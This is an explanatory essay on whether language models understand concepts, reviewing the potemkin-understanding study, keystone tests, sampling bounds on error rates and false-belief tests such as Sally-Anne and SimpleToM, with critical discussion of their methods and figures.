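For Mancoridis and colleagues, a concept is a set of rules that sorts things, as the rules for a haiku sort poems. That Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 is a fact and not a concept, because no rule for other cases follows from it. They write X for the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible examples of it and possible definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function

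f: X → {0, 1}

which gives 1 for each string that it treats as valid and 0 for each that it doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that human beings can have, so every member of F_h other than f\* is a way for a person to misunderstand the concept.

There are far too many possible poems for anyone to compare f with f\* on all of them. Exams work anyway, according to Mancoridis and colleagues, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a question or two will expose the mistake. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that exposes every human misunderstanding:

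if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose people misunderstand "haiku" in only three ways. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, some accept any three lines, and some accept any three lines totalling 17 syllables. An examiner has three poems to show them, and the 5-8-5 poem happens to be about snow.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem (about snow) | 7-5-5 poem |
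|---|---|---|---|
| f\*: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5, but any three lines if the poem mentions snow | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 5-7-5 poem and the 7-5-5 poem together are a keystone set. Of the people we have imagined, only those who understand haikus accept the first and reject the second. The 5-7-5 poem is not a keystone set by itself, because people with two of the three misunderstandings also accept it.

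Suppose a language model has learned the rule in the bottom row, which no person has learned. It judges both keystone poems correctly but accepts the 5-8-5 poem. This model has potemkin understanding, which means that its interpretation agrees with f\* on a keystone set but is not f\*, and the 5-8-5 poem is a potemkin.

Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the set of interpretations that language models can have, and conclude that a keystone test is valid for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models misunderstand in the same ways as people. This condition is stricter than necessary. It would be enough if every misunderstanding in F_l led to at least one wrong answer on the keystone questions, whether or not any person shared it. But nobody has a list of F_l, so anyone who infers from a model's bar exam score that it understands the law is assuming that its misunderstandings would resemble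 people's.

The snow rule is the same kind of rule as Kripke's quus. Teachers can ignore such rules because pupils hardly ever follow them, but researchers would have to test separately whether language models follow them.

Even for people, a keystone set is only as good as the examiner's knowledge of how people misunderstand the concept. Someone who thinks a haiku is any three lines with the longest in the middle would correctly accept the 5-7-5 poem and reject the 7-5-5 poem. If such people exist, those two poems are not a keystone set.

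### Thirty-two concepts

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a single question, a request for a definition, as the keystone. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Nine came from game theory, such as Pareto optimality (an outcome where nobody can do better without making someone else worse off). Eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because one has already invested in it).

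When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers looked at how well it did on three other tasks:

- *Classifying.* The model had to say whether something was a true instance of the concept. The literary examples came from the researchers and from recent poetry competitions, and economics PhD students wrote the games. For the biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists voted on whether the writer of a post showed a particular bias.
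- *Generating.* The model had to produce an instance that met certain constraints. It might have to write a literary example about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or a scenario that showed two biases but not a third.
- *Editing.* The model had to change something so that it became, or stopped being, an instance. It might have to fill in the missing part of a haiku or add a line of dialogue that removed a bias from a Reddit post.

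The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then calculated a potemkin rate for each task, which is based on the share of questions that a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The summary table in the conference version gives 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models average 0.55, which is also the figure in the detailed table.)

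The classification score of 0.55 means that the models got 27.5% of the classifications wrong. Random guessing would get half of them right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 equivalent to guessing. They didn't double the other two rates, because tasks such as writing a haiku can't be done by guessing, so 0.40 means that 40% of the answers were wrong. The table below gives the percentage of wrong answers for every task, without the doubling.

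| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Doubling the error rate makes some sense. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, half of its guesses will be wrong, so twice its error rate is the share of questions it guessed on. But we don't know that the models were guessing, and a reader who takes 0.55 for the share of wrong answers will think the models did worse than chance.

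GPT-4o stated correctly that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any length between 5 and 9 would work. A model correctly defined a slant rhyme but wrongly gave "glow" and "leather" as an example.

A teacher might want to see a pupil apply a definition as well as state it. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by simulating longer keystone sets, in which a model also had to classify up to four examples correctly. They counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten further classifications right. The average score was 0.19 with the definition alone and 0.40 with four classifications added. They call the improvement modest, but the score doubled. The standard is also demanding, since a system that made random errors on 9% of its classifications would get ten in a row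 right only about 39% of the time. A definition was thus a poor guide to how these models would classify examples, and a few actual classifications were noticeably better.

### What else could explain the errors

Calling an error a potemkin implies that a person who had answered the keystone question correctly wouldn't make it, but the researchers did not give the tasks to people. They responded to the concern that people would fail too by presenting errors that someone who understood the concept would not make. Because they selected these errors for that purpose, we can't infer from them how many of the other errors were similar.

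Some of the tasks look hard for people. One of the game theory tasks asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs for two players, with no number used twice and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. A student who understands Pareto optimality could easily lose track of one of the 18 numbers. Consistent with this, Gemini 2.0 classified 82% of the games correctly and Qwen2-VL about 73%, but both failed every game theory generation task. The samples are also tiny, since each model produced at most one game for each of the nine concepts.

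Claude 3.5 made no errors when generating or editing examples of psychological biases, but it disagreed with the psychologists about 31% of the Reddit classifications. These disagreements may partly reflect how debatable the cases are. In one post, a 19-year-old worries that his girlfriend won't let him see her phone, and the psychologists had to decide from the post alone whether he shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people are more selfish than oneself.

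The right answers are clearer for rhymes and haikus, but a wrong answer may have little to do with the concept. A language model receives text as tokens, not sounds. Someone who learned English only from books might define rhyme perfectly and still think "cough" rhymes with "though". We would say this person understands rhyme but doesn't know how the words are pronounced. Some of the models' errors with rhymes and syllables may likewise come from a lack of information about pronunciation.

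A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, also objects to the missing human baseline and the doubling. It rejects the idea of a keystone too, because students often memorise definitions and standard problems for an exam without understanding them deeply. This is a fair objection to using a single definition as the keystone, but not to the framework itself. If students do this, a definition was never a keystone for them, and the examiner needs a longer set of questions. The post also halves the error rates for all three tasks, when only the classification rates had been doubled, so it reports 20% errors for generating and editing instead of 40%. Even with these lower figures, its author guesses that people would do better and accepts the study as some evidence that models generalise badly.

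This seems about right. We can't tell how many of the errors were potemkins in the strict sense, because that depends on what people would have done. But the models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, and an examiner who relied on them would have greatly overestimated how well the models could use the concepts.

### Models that reject their own examples

A model that keeps misusing a concept may have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or it may apply the concept inconsistently. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models (the original seven and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) to produce five instances and five non-instances of each concept. They then showed each model each of its own answers in a separate query and asked whether it was an instance. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's judgment did not match what it had been trying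 to produce.

GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself in 32% of cases. Claude 3.5 scored 0.61 overall, but 1.04 on the game theory concepts, where it contradicted itself in 52% of cases, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. o3-mini scored 0.03, or 1.5% of cases. The average was 0.22.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' failures reflect incoherence as well as mistaken ideas. This is convincing for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but less convincing for some other models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself in only 2% of cases but failed 52% of the editing tasks. Consistency doesn't prove understanding, since Wittgenstein's pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 would presumably approve of his own series if he saw it again.

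Incoherence can even be a good sign. If someone rereads their poem and notices that a word doesn't rhyme, the correction is evidence that they understand rhyme. GPT-4o correctly answered that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, and insisting that they did would have been worse. The lowest incoherence scores also belong to o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models trained to write out their working before they answer. They can reject a word and choose another before giving their final answer. GPT-4o was not trained to do this, so its high score may partly reflect having less opportunity to check its work.

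In 2023, Peter West and colleagues described a gap in the opposite direction, which they called the generative AI paradox. Models could produce expert-looking work that they could not reliably judge or answer questions about. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, point out that models and people may differ in this respect. Most people can tell a good novel from a bad one but could not write either. Someone who has written a good novel can nearly always answer questions about it, so we tend to treat good work as proof of understanding. With a language model, success at producing examples is not reliable evidence that it can judge them, or the reverse. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how often a model applies the same concept when it generates an output and when it evaluates that output.

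Mancoridis and colleagues also built an automatic test that needs no human graders. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, it had to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers in separate queries. The researchers counted a potemkin whenever it rejected an answer written to be correct or accepted one written to be wrong. On average, 31% of the grades were not the expected ones, which the researchers doubled to give a potemkin rate of 0.62.

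In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins and then wrote a new one, in which one speaker's father's grandfather and the other speaker's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the speakers are third cousins. This is correct, because each is a great-grandchild of one of the brothers. But Claude then graded this answer as wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe 0.62 as a lower bound on the true rate, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers, which this test wouldn't detect. But the argument assumes that every disagreement is a conceptual error. The test also counts a potemkin when a model makes an arithmetic slip and catches it while grading, or when it tries to add a subtle error, accidentally leaves the answer correct, and then rightly accepts it. The grading instructions require answers to be completely correct, including their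 reasoning, so a model may also reject an answer for loose wording.

The results of the two tests of self-agreement don't match very well. Claude 3.5 was one of the most incoherent models when it judged its own examples, but it had the lowest rate on the automatic test, at 0.36. Gemini 2.0 had one of the better incoherence scores, 0.09, but the highest automatic rate, 0.86. The LessWrong post also reports that the reasoning models were more coherent but did no better on the automatic test. If both tests measured how well a model grasps its concepts, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. The incoherence test is easier to interpret because the model judges a single example and does not have to write its own test questions.

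### The same idea with newer models

All of these models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the original tests on models from 2026. The closest study, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), applies the same idea to puzzles made of coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The study adds five more tasks for each rule. The model has to write a program that carries out the rule, identify which of five pairs obey it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

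Beger and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 well-known puzzles. These three produced the correct output grid for 84% to 89% of the puzzles, but the five models passed all five additional tasks on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues designed, the models passed all five additional tasks on between 1% and 8%.

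Part of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tasks 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues report a baseline of this kind for comparison, and they also looked for contradictions directly. Models frequently broke a rule in the other tasks even when they had written a correct program for it. This is the same pattern as in the potemkin study, but in newer models and with a definition that a computer can check.

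Luck also plays a part. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another. Although these totals make the model look very stable, only 146 puzzles were in both groups. For dozens of rules, the model seemed to understand in one run but not in the other.

This study also lacks a proper human baseline. For each of the 50 new puzzles, Beger et al. checked that at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the correct output. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but not that a person who has solved one would pass the other five tasks. The models mostly ran at settings that limited how much they could reason before answering, and might have done better if allowed to reason more.

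### Understanding as a whole range of answers

One response is to give up keystones and test everything we would expect from someone who understands. Keyon Vafa, who co-wrote the potemkin study, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that researchers have no consensus on what it would mean for something to understand. Leyton-Brown and Shoham had offered a definition in 2024 that relies entirely on answers to questions.

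They start from the observation that nobody simply understands. One understands arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. They call this subject matter the scope and define it as a set of questions, together with a probability for each question that says how likely an examiner is to ask it. Natural rewordings of a question belong to the scope too. Every possible answer, including "I don't know", gets a score between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0 is ridiculous. A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

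- its average score over the whole scope is at least a passing grade, for example 0.7
- the probability that it gives a ridiculous answer is below a very small threshold, for example 0.001

"I don't know" is a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1, but it can earn a high score on an unsolved problem in mathematics. We need the second condition because a high average can hide absurd errors. We would doubt that a doctor understood medicine if she recommended bleach as a treatment in two answers out of 100, even if the other 98 were excellent.

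This is an ability-based account, but unlike Dr Benchmark's, it requires the examiner to say at the start which performances count. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also hold that understanding consists in the answers a system gives. They appeal to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who held that our conception of a thing's practical effects is our whole conception of the thing. On their view, inspecting the system's internals would reveal nothing further about its understanding, but one can accept their test without accepting that view.

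In these terms, the potemkin study used too narrow a scope. If the scope for "haiku" includes requests to define, recognise, write and repair haikus, a correct definition is only one good answer, and the model still has to do well on the other requests.

### What a random sample can prove

No examiner can ask every question in an interesting scope, but she can draw questions at random and work out how much the answers prove. Suppose that a model answers 300 random questions without an error. If its true error rate were 1%, the probability of 300 correct answers in a row would be

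0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or slightly less than one in twenty. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the corresponding limits for ridiculous answers. If there are none in 100 questions, the rate is below about 3%. After 1,000 questions the limit is 0.3%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%. They suggest that 1,000 questions are often enough to estimate the average score, but that ruling out ridiculous answers usually takes 10,000. If human graders charge ten dollars for each answer, that costs $100,000, and developers would have to pay it again whenever they retrained the model.

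By this standard, the tests of single concepts have been very short. Mancoridis and colleagues gave models ten examples to classify for each literary and game theory concept. A model that gets all ten right may still have an error rate of up to 26%, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that it has no gap in understanding. Their results are informative mainly because they combine many concepts and because the models made so many errors, which can easily reveal a gap even on a short test.

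The calculation works for a scope of any size, but it applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose that the examiner tests addition by picking two whole numbers at random between zero and a million. The chance that both are below 1,000 is about one in a million. A model that got only these small sums wrong would almost certainly answer 300 questions perfectly, and its error rate would indeed be below 1%, even though it couldn't add 7 and 5. The examiner can prevent this by giving small sums a higher probability, as the framework allows, but only if it occurs to her that a model could fail at something so easy. Leyton-Brown and Shoham recognise that examiners might leave out obvious questions, but they suspect that a system without the obvious knowledge would eventually fail on harder questions too. This is usually true of people, but the potemkin results give some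 reason to doubt it for models.

Random sampling from one task also doesn't show how a model will do on a different task. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions can be expected to score about 95% on other questions of the same sort. But to infer that it can use the concepts the exam tested, we have to assume that it has no potemkins.

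### When one explanation counts for many answers

Teachers manage with far fewer than 10,000 questions, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham think explanations are one reason. A good explanation describes a procedure that applies to many questions. Suppose a pupil multiplies 34 by 27 and writes out the method of long multiplication beside the answer. If the method is right, we know how she would answer a vast number of questions she hasn't been asked.

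Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate how much testing this can save. In their example, half of the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half about literature. Once the system has given a correct procedure for multiplication, the examiner only needs to ask about literature. If the system gets a third of the literature questions right, each literature question improves the estimate of the system's average score as much as four questions drawn from the whole scope would.

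The explanation has to be an unambiguous procedure, such as an equation, a piece of code or a table that the system consulted. A paragraph that only sounds like an explanation gets no credit. The calculation also assumes that the system used the procedure it described and would apply it reliably to every other question of that type. Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe both assumptions as optimistic.

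The potemkin study casts doubt on the assumption that models reliably apply the definitions they give. A definition of "haiku" is almost a procedure for identifying one by counting the lines and then the syllables. A model that reliably applied its correct definition would classify haikus correctly, except when it miscounted syllables. But the seven models misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, even though they had defined the concepts correctly. In the grid puzzles, where a definition is a precise program, the newer models also contradicted rules that they had stated correctly.

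An examiner could avoid the problem by having a computer run the program that the model wrote. The computer would run it without fail, and the model and the computer together would deserve credit for every case the procedure covers. But to credit the model alone, we have to see it apply the rule itself. The same is true of the concept of false belief. A model may correctly say what a character thinks and then mispredict what the character will do.

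## False beliefs: naming what someone thinks and predicting what they will do

Psychologists' best-known test of whether a child has the concept of belief uses false beliefs. In the version that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away. While she is gone, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. Most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble is, but most five-year-olds point to the basket.

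If Anne had left the marble alone, the task would not test whether a child understands beliefs, because a child who knew nothing about them could answer correctly by pointing at the marble. The rules "people look where the thing is" and "people look where they think it is" give different predictions only when someone has a false belief. Daniel Dennett and other philosophers had made this point in 1978, after psychologists began to ask whether chimpanzees had a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and intentions. Baron-Cohen and his colleagues also asked children where the marble really was and where it had been at the start, so that they could exclude those who had lost track of the story.

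Passing the task still requires more than the concept of belief. The child must also follow the story, interpret the question as intended, and resist pointing to where the marble really is. In 1991, Michael Siegal and Karen Beattie found that more three-year-olds succeeded when the experimenter asked where the character would look *first*. Adding that word is unlikely to have taught them what a belief is, so some of the earlier failures must have had another cause.

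### Popcorn in a bag marked "chocolate"

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave similar stories to language models in early 2023. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. The models had to complete sentences about what Sam believes is in the bag and what she is looking forward to eating. A version of GPT-3.5 solved about 90% of the tasks, and Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of their improving language skills.

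Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks by making small changes to the same stories. He made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, and the model still completed the sentence with "chocolate". It did the same when Sam couldn't read, and when she had filled the bag herself. These answers fit the rule "name whatever is on the label", which also gives the right answer to the original story. Ullman concluded that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. That seems right for the transparent bag, since anyone who keeps track of what Sam can see should find that story easier than the original.

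Kosinski added such checks in the version he published in 2024. Each of his 40 tasks now included stories in which the character's belief was true, for example because the container was open. A model got credit for a task only if it answered every version correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks under this stricter rule, about as many as six-year-olds did in earlier studies.

In the largest early comparison with people, also published in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave a range of theory-of-mind tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 1,907 human participants. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs but poorly on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one faux pas story, a visitor calls her friend's curtains horrible, unaware that the friend has just bought them. When asked whether the visitor knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply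 that it couldn't tell from the story. Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was *more likely* that she knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 got these questions right, so its earlier errors had come from avoiding a definite answer.

Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It did better than people on the faux pas stories, but when Strachan and colleagues changed the stories so that the speaker probably did know, it still answered that the speaker didn't. Its high score seems to have come from giving that answer regardless of the story.

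### Three questions about a can of crisps

An experimenter can ask where Sally will look, which calls for a prediction about her behaviour, or what Sally thinks. A model might answer one of these questions correctly and not the other. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow, each with two possible answers: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

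The can is opaque and sealed, so Mary doesn't know about the mould. She is on her way to the cashier, presumably because she wants the crisps, and she will pay because she knows of no reason not to. Paying is reasonable, because whether an action is reasonable depends on what the person could have known at the time. If the mould had been visible through a clear plastic bag, all three answers would be different. The stories avoid words such as "see", "notice" and "believe", so a model has to infer what Mary can know from the description of the can.

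Gu and colleagues tested 21 models. The leading ones, including GPT-5, answered the awareness question correctly more than 95% of the time, but GPT-5 and several others scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the behaviour question. Only o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, got more than 80% of the behaviour questions right, with 84.1%.

Some of the lower scores are well below chance. Claude 3 Haiku was right about awareness in 87.2% of the stories but about behaviour in only 23.6%, where guessing would have given 50%. In about three stories out of four, it expected the character to act on a fact that the character couldn't know. Three-year-olds make the same mistake about the marble. A more charitable explanation is that stories that open with mould usually go on to be about the mould. But human readers know this too, and Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent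 across the three questions than the models are.

### How large the gap is, and where

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, investigated what would narrow the gap between three fairly small models' performance on explicit and applied questions. They call a question explicit if it asks what someone's mental state is, and applied if it asks the model to use that state to predict or judge something. The gap is the percentage of explicit questions a model gets right minus the percentage of applied questions it gets right.

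On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgement questions. Its combined accuracy on these two types of applied question was 27.5%, about 72 points lower than on the awareness questions. The gap was about 64 points for GPT-oss-20B and 21 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

The gap was much smaller on two other test sets. The first, OpenToM, has longer stories with several characters. In one example, Amir, who likes scarves, watches Diego move a scarf from a basket into a donation bin. The explicit question is how Amir feels about this, and the applied question is how, from Amir's perspective, the fullness of the basket has changed. The gaps on OpenToM ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. On DynToM, where a character's beliefs and feelings change over five episodes, Llama did 13.7 points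 worse on the applied questions and GPT-oss 4.9 points worse, but Qwen did 7.3 points better.

These smaller gaps are not necessarily a sign of better understanding, because a model that can do neither task would also have little or no gap. On DynToM, GPT-oss scored 16.6% on the explicit questions and 11.7% on the applied ones, while guessing among the seven or eight possible answers would get about 14% right. The applied questions also differ from one test set to another. Working out how full a basket is takes some reasoning about Amir's knowledge, but it is quite different from predicting what he will do.

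The main character is unaware in every SimpleToM story, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no" and the right answer to the judgement question is always "reasonable". A program that ignored the story and always answered "no" would score 100% on awareness. GPT-oss scored 100% on awareness and 3.1% on judgement, as expected of a system that leans towards the negative answer whatever the story. Such a leaning can't fully explain its results, because it also got 69.6% of the behaviour questions right, and neither answer to those is a "no". But to find out whether a model recognises ignorance, researchers also need stories in which the character knows, such as Ullman's transparent bag. Without them, Llama's 99.4% may be as misleading as Llama 2's success on the faux pas stories.

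### What helped, and by how much

Saxena and colleagues compared two explanations of the gap. Either the models lack some of the reasoning that leads from a belief to a prediction, or they have what they need but often fail to use it. If the second explanation is right, a little help should be enough. On SimpleToM they tried several kinds:

- *An instruction.* The prompt told the model to think step by step.
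- *An example.* The prompt included one behaviour question about a similar situation, with its correct answer.
- *Brief retraining.* The researchers used the same answered question to make three small updates to a set of weights added to the model, asked the new question, and then undid the updates.
- *A reminder.* The model first answered the awareness question. The researchers put that question and the model's own answer into the prompt, right or wrong, before asking about behaviour or judgement.

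The table gives Llama's scores and, for all three models, the share of the original gap that each kind of help closed. The shares are calculated from the scores Saxena and colleagues report. A minus sign means the applied answers got worse.

| Help | Llama: behaviour | Llama: judgement | Gap closed, Llama | Gap closed, Qwen | Gap closed, GPT-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 26.2% | | | |
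| Instruction | 32.7% | 38.3% | 11% | −9% | 6% |
| Brief retraining | 37.1% | 26.4% | 6% | 11% | 3% |
| Example | 66.0% | 14.0% | 17% | −45% | 22% |
| Reminder | 63.2% | 34.0% | 29% | 54% | 15% |
| Reminder and retraining | 69.7% | 33.7% | 34% | 67% | 18% |

The reminder is the most interesting of these because it adds only an answer the model has already given. With it, Llama's score on predicting behaviour more than doubled, so Llama must have been able to infer "Mary will pay" from "Mary doesn't know" in many stories where it hadn't done so unprompted. But with the reminder, the model doesn't have to work out which fact matters. Someone who understands false belief notices without help that Mary's ignorance is relevant, and Llama did not show that it could do this.

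The example raised Llama's score on behaviour by 37 points but lowered its score on judgement by 12. If it had improved Llama's grasp of belief in general, both scores should have gone up. Llama may instead have picked up something about how to answer behaviour questions. For GPT-oss, an example from a different type of situation worked better than one from the same type. It brought the model's judgement score to 42.2%, which is far above 3.1% but still below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

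On DynToM, telling the models what the characters thought didn't help much. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each episode and asked how these had changed. Llama got 22.0% of the answers right with the table and 19.7% without it, and GPT-oss got 14.5% with it and 13.0% without it.

According to Saxena and colleagues, an improvement with help shows that the ordinary test underestimated what the model could achieve, but not that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, because the help may have supplied some. If the model still fails, that shows only that these kinds of help didn't work.

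They also point out that nobody knows whether their results hold for much larger models. GPT-5's scores suggest that the gap on SimpleToM persisted well into 2025, but none of these studies tested a leading model from 2026. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan a series of actions that would give other agents particular beliefs, without using conversation to persuade them. GPT-5 completed around 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did, but changes of context affected its performance more than theirs. For some models, failing a question about beliefs predicted failing the matching planning task, but this was not true of GPT-5. So a model that answers a question about someone's belief incorrectly may still be able to act on that belief.

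### When a failure is not a lack of understanding

If a student who understands false belief loses track of a question about what Alice thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks, we blame the length of the chain. Noam Chomsky made the distinction between competence and performance central to linguistics in the 1960s for similar reasons, since people who know their language still stumble over long sentences. It is harder to make this allowance for a language model because we have less intuition about what else might cause its mistakes.

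How researchers read off a model's answer can greatly change its score. On judgement questions about the same stories, Qwen-2.5-7B got 23.4% right when Gu and colleagues tested it and 74.0% when Saxena and colleagues did. Gu and colleagues prompted the model for the letter of an answer, while Saxena and colleagues calculated which answer it was more likely to write, without having it reply. A change in what Qwen understands about reasonable action can't explain the 50-point gap between the two studies.

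This scoring method particularly disadvantages GPT-oss, a reasoning model. As Saxena and colleagues describe their procedure, they scored the possible answers directly after the prompt, even when it included an instruction to think step by step, so the models apparently never got to write down any steps. The success of o1-preview, which did get to reason first, suggests that being able to reason before answering matters.

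Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that we should make the same allowances for machines as we do for children and animals. One of his examples concerns image-recognition networks that labelled a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "stripes", so their answer doesn't prove that they didn't know what a school bus is. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had people choose from the same labels, people tended to choose the same ones as the machine. To make comparisons fair, Firestone recommends giving the machine human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each so that it measures the same ability in both.

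Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply this reasoning to language models. One anthropocentric bias they describe is overlooking an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, because it doesn't hinder people. They discuss a study of sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, in which people seemed to do much better than language models. But only the people had practised with feedback beforehand. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did at least as well as the people.

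The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is dismissing a model's success because it succeeds in a different way from us. Someone might say that a model can't have the concept of belief because it only calculates which words are likely to come next. For Millière and Rathkopf, this is an objection only if the model's way of answering is also less general than ours. They are right to require this. The transparent bag counted against GPT-3.5 because it revealed a case where the model's method failed, not because the method was different from ours.

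Their argument works in both directions, though. If human participants need practice before a comparison is fair to them, then people compared with a model that gets a reminder on the SimpleToM test should get the reminder too. And if we excuse a model's failures because it faces obstacles that people don't, we should be equally suspicious of advantages that people don't have. For example, a model may have been trained on some of the many books and articles that tell the story of Sally and Anne, which three-year-olds haven't read.

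### Trying prompts until one works

An obvious objection to blaming a model's failures on the prompt is that no result can then count against the claim that the model has the competence. After each failure, the model's defender can try another prompt. If the tenth one works, the defender can say that the model had the competence all along, and if it fails, that the eleventh might work.

Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose a program guesses at random on ten questions about beliefs, each with two options. It will get at least eight right about 5% of the time. If a researcher tries 20 prompts, and each leads to a fresh set of guesses, the chance that at least one prompt produces a score of eight or more is about two in three. A researcher who publishes only that prompt's result will report an ability the program doesn't have.

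The objection applies to an open-ended search, but not to all help. A researcher can choose a prompt using one set of stories and then test it, unchanged, on new ones, where a prompt that was merely lucky will lose its advantage. She can also state in advance which kinds of help she will accept and what result would make her give up the claim.

A researcher also needs to check that the help doesn't contain the answer. "Remember that Mary can't see the mould" gives the model most of the answer. "Consider what Mary can see" doesn't, because it would suit a story with a transparent bag equally well, and there the correct answer is the opposite. Researchers could test Saxena and colleagues' reminder in a similar way, by replacing the model's own answer with "yes, Mary is aware of the mould" and seeing whether the model now predicts that she will report it. If the prediction changes to match the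 stated belief, the model is using the belief. If the model still predicts that Mary will pay, the reminder was working in some other way.

Even then, the reported result should mention the help. Llama predicts behaviour correctly in 63.2% of these stories when the prompt includes its own answer about awareness, and in 28.9% when it doesn't. The higher figure is better evidence of what the model can do. But a company that wants a chatbot to notice when a customer has misunderstood a contract should care about the lower figure, because customers don't tell the chatbot what they don't know.

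### What researchers assume before they test

Some critics think the problem starts with the choice of test. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like descriptions of language models had become more common. One assumption they question is that we should evaluate models with tests originally made for people. False-belief tasks are a clear example, since psychologists designed them around the mistakes that children make.

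In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, Adrian de Wynter (2026) builds a tiny neural network inside an old strategy game, using goats to carry the signals. A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1, according to his project page, *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*. In principle, a whole language model could run this way and give the same answers as a chatbot, but few people would feel that the goats understood them. De Wynter concludes that how we interpret a system's behaviour depends partly on what the system looks like, so researchers need to state what they are measuring.

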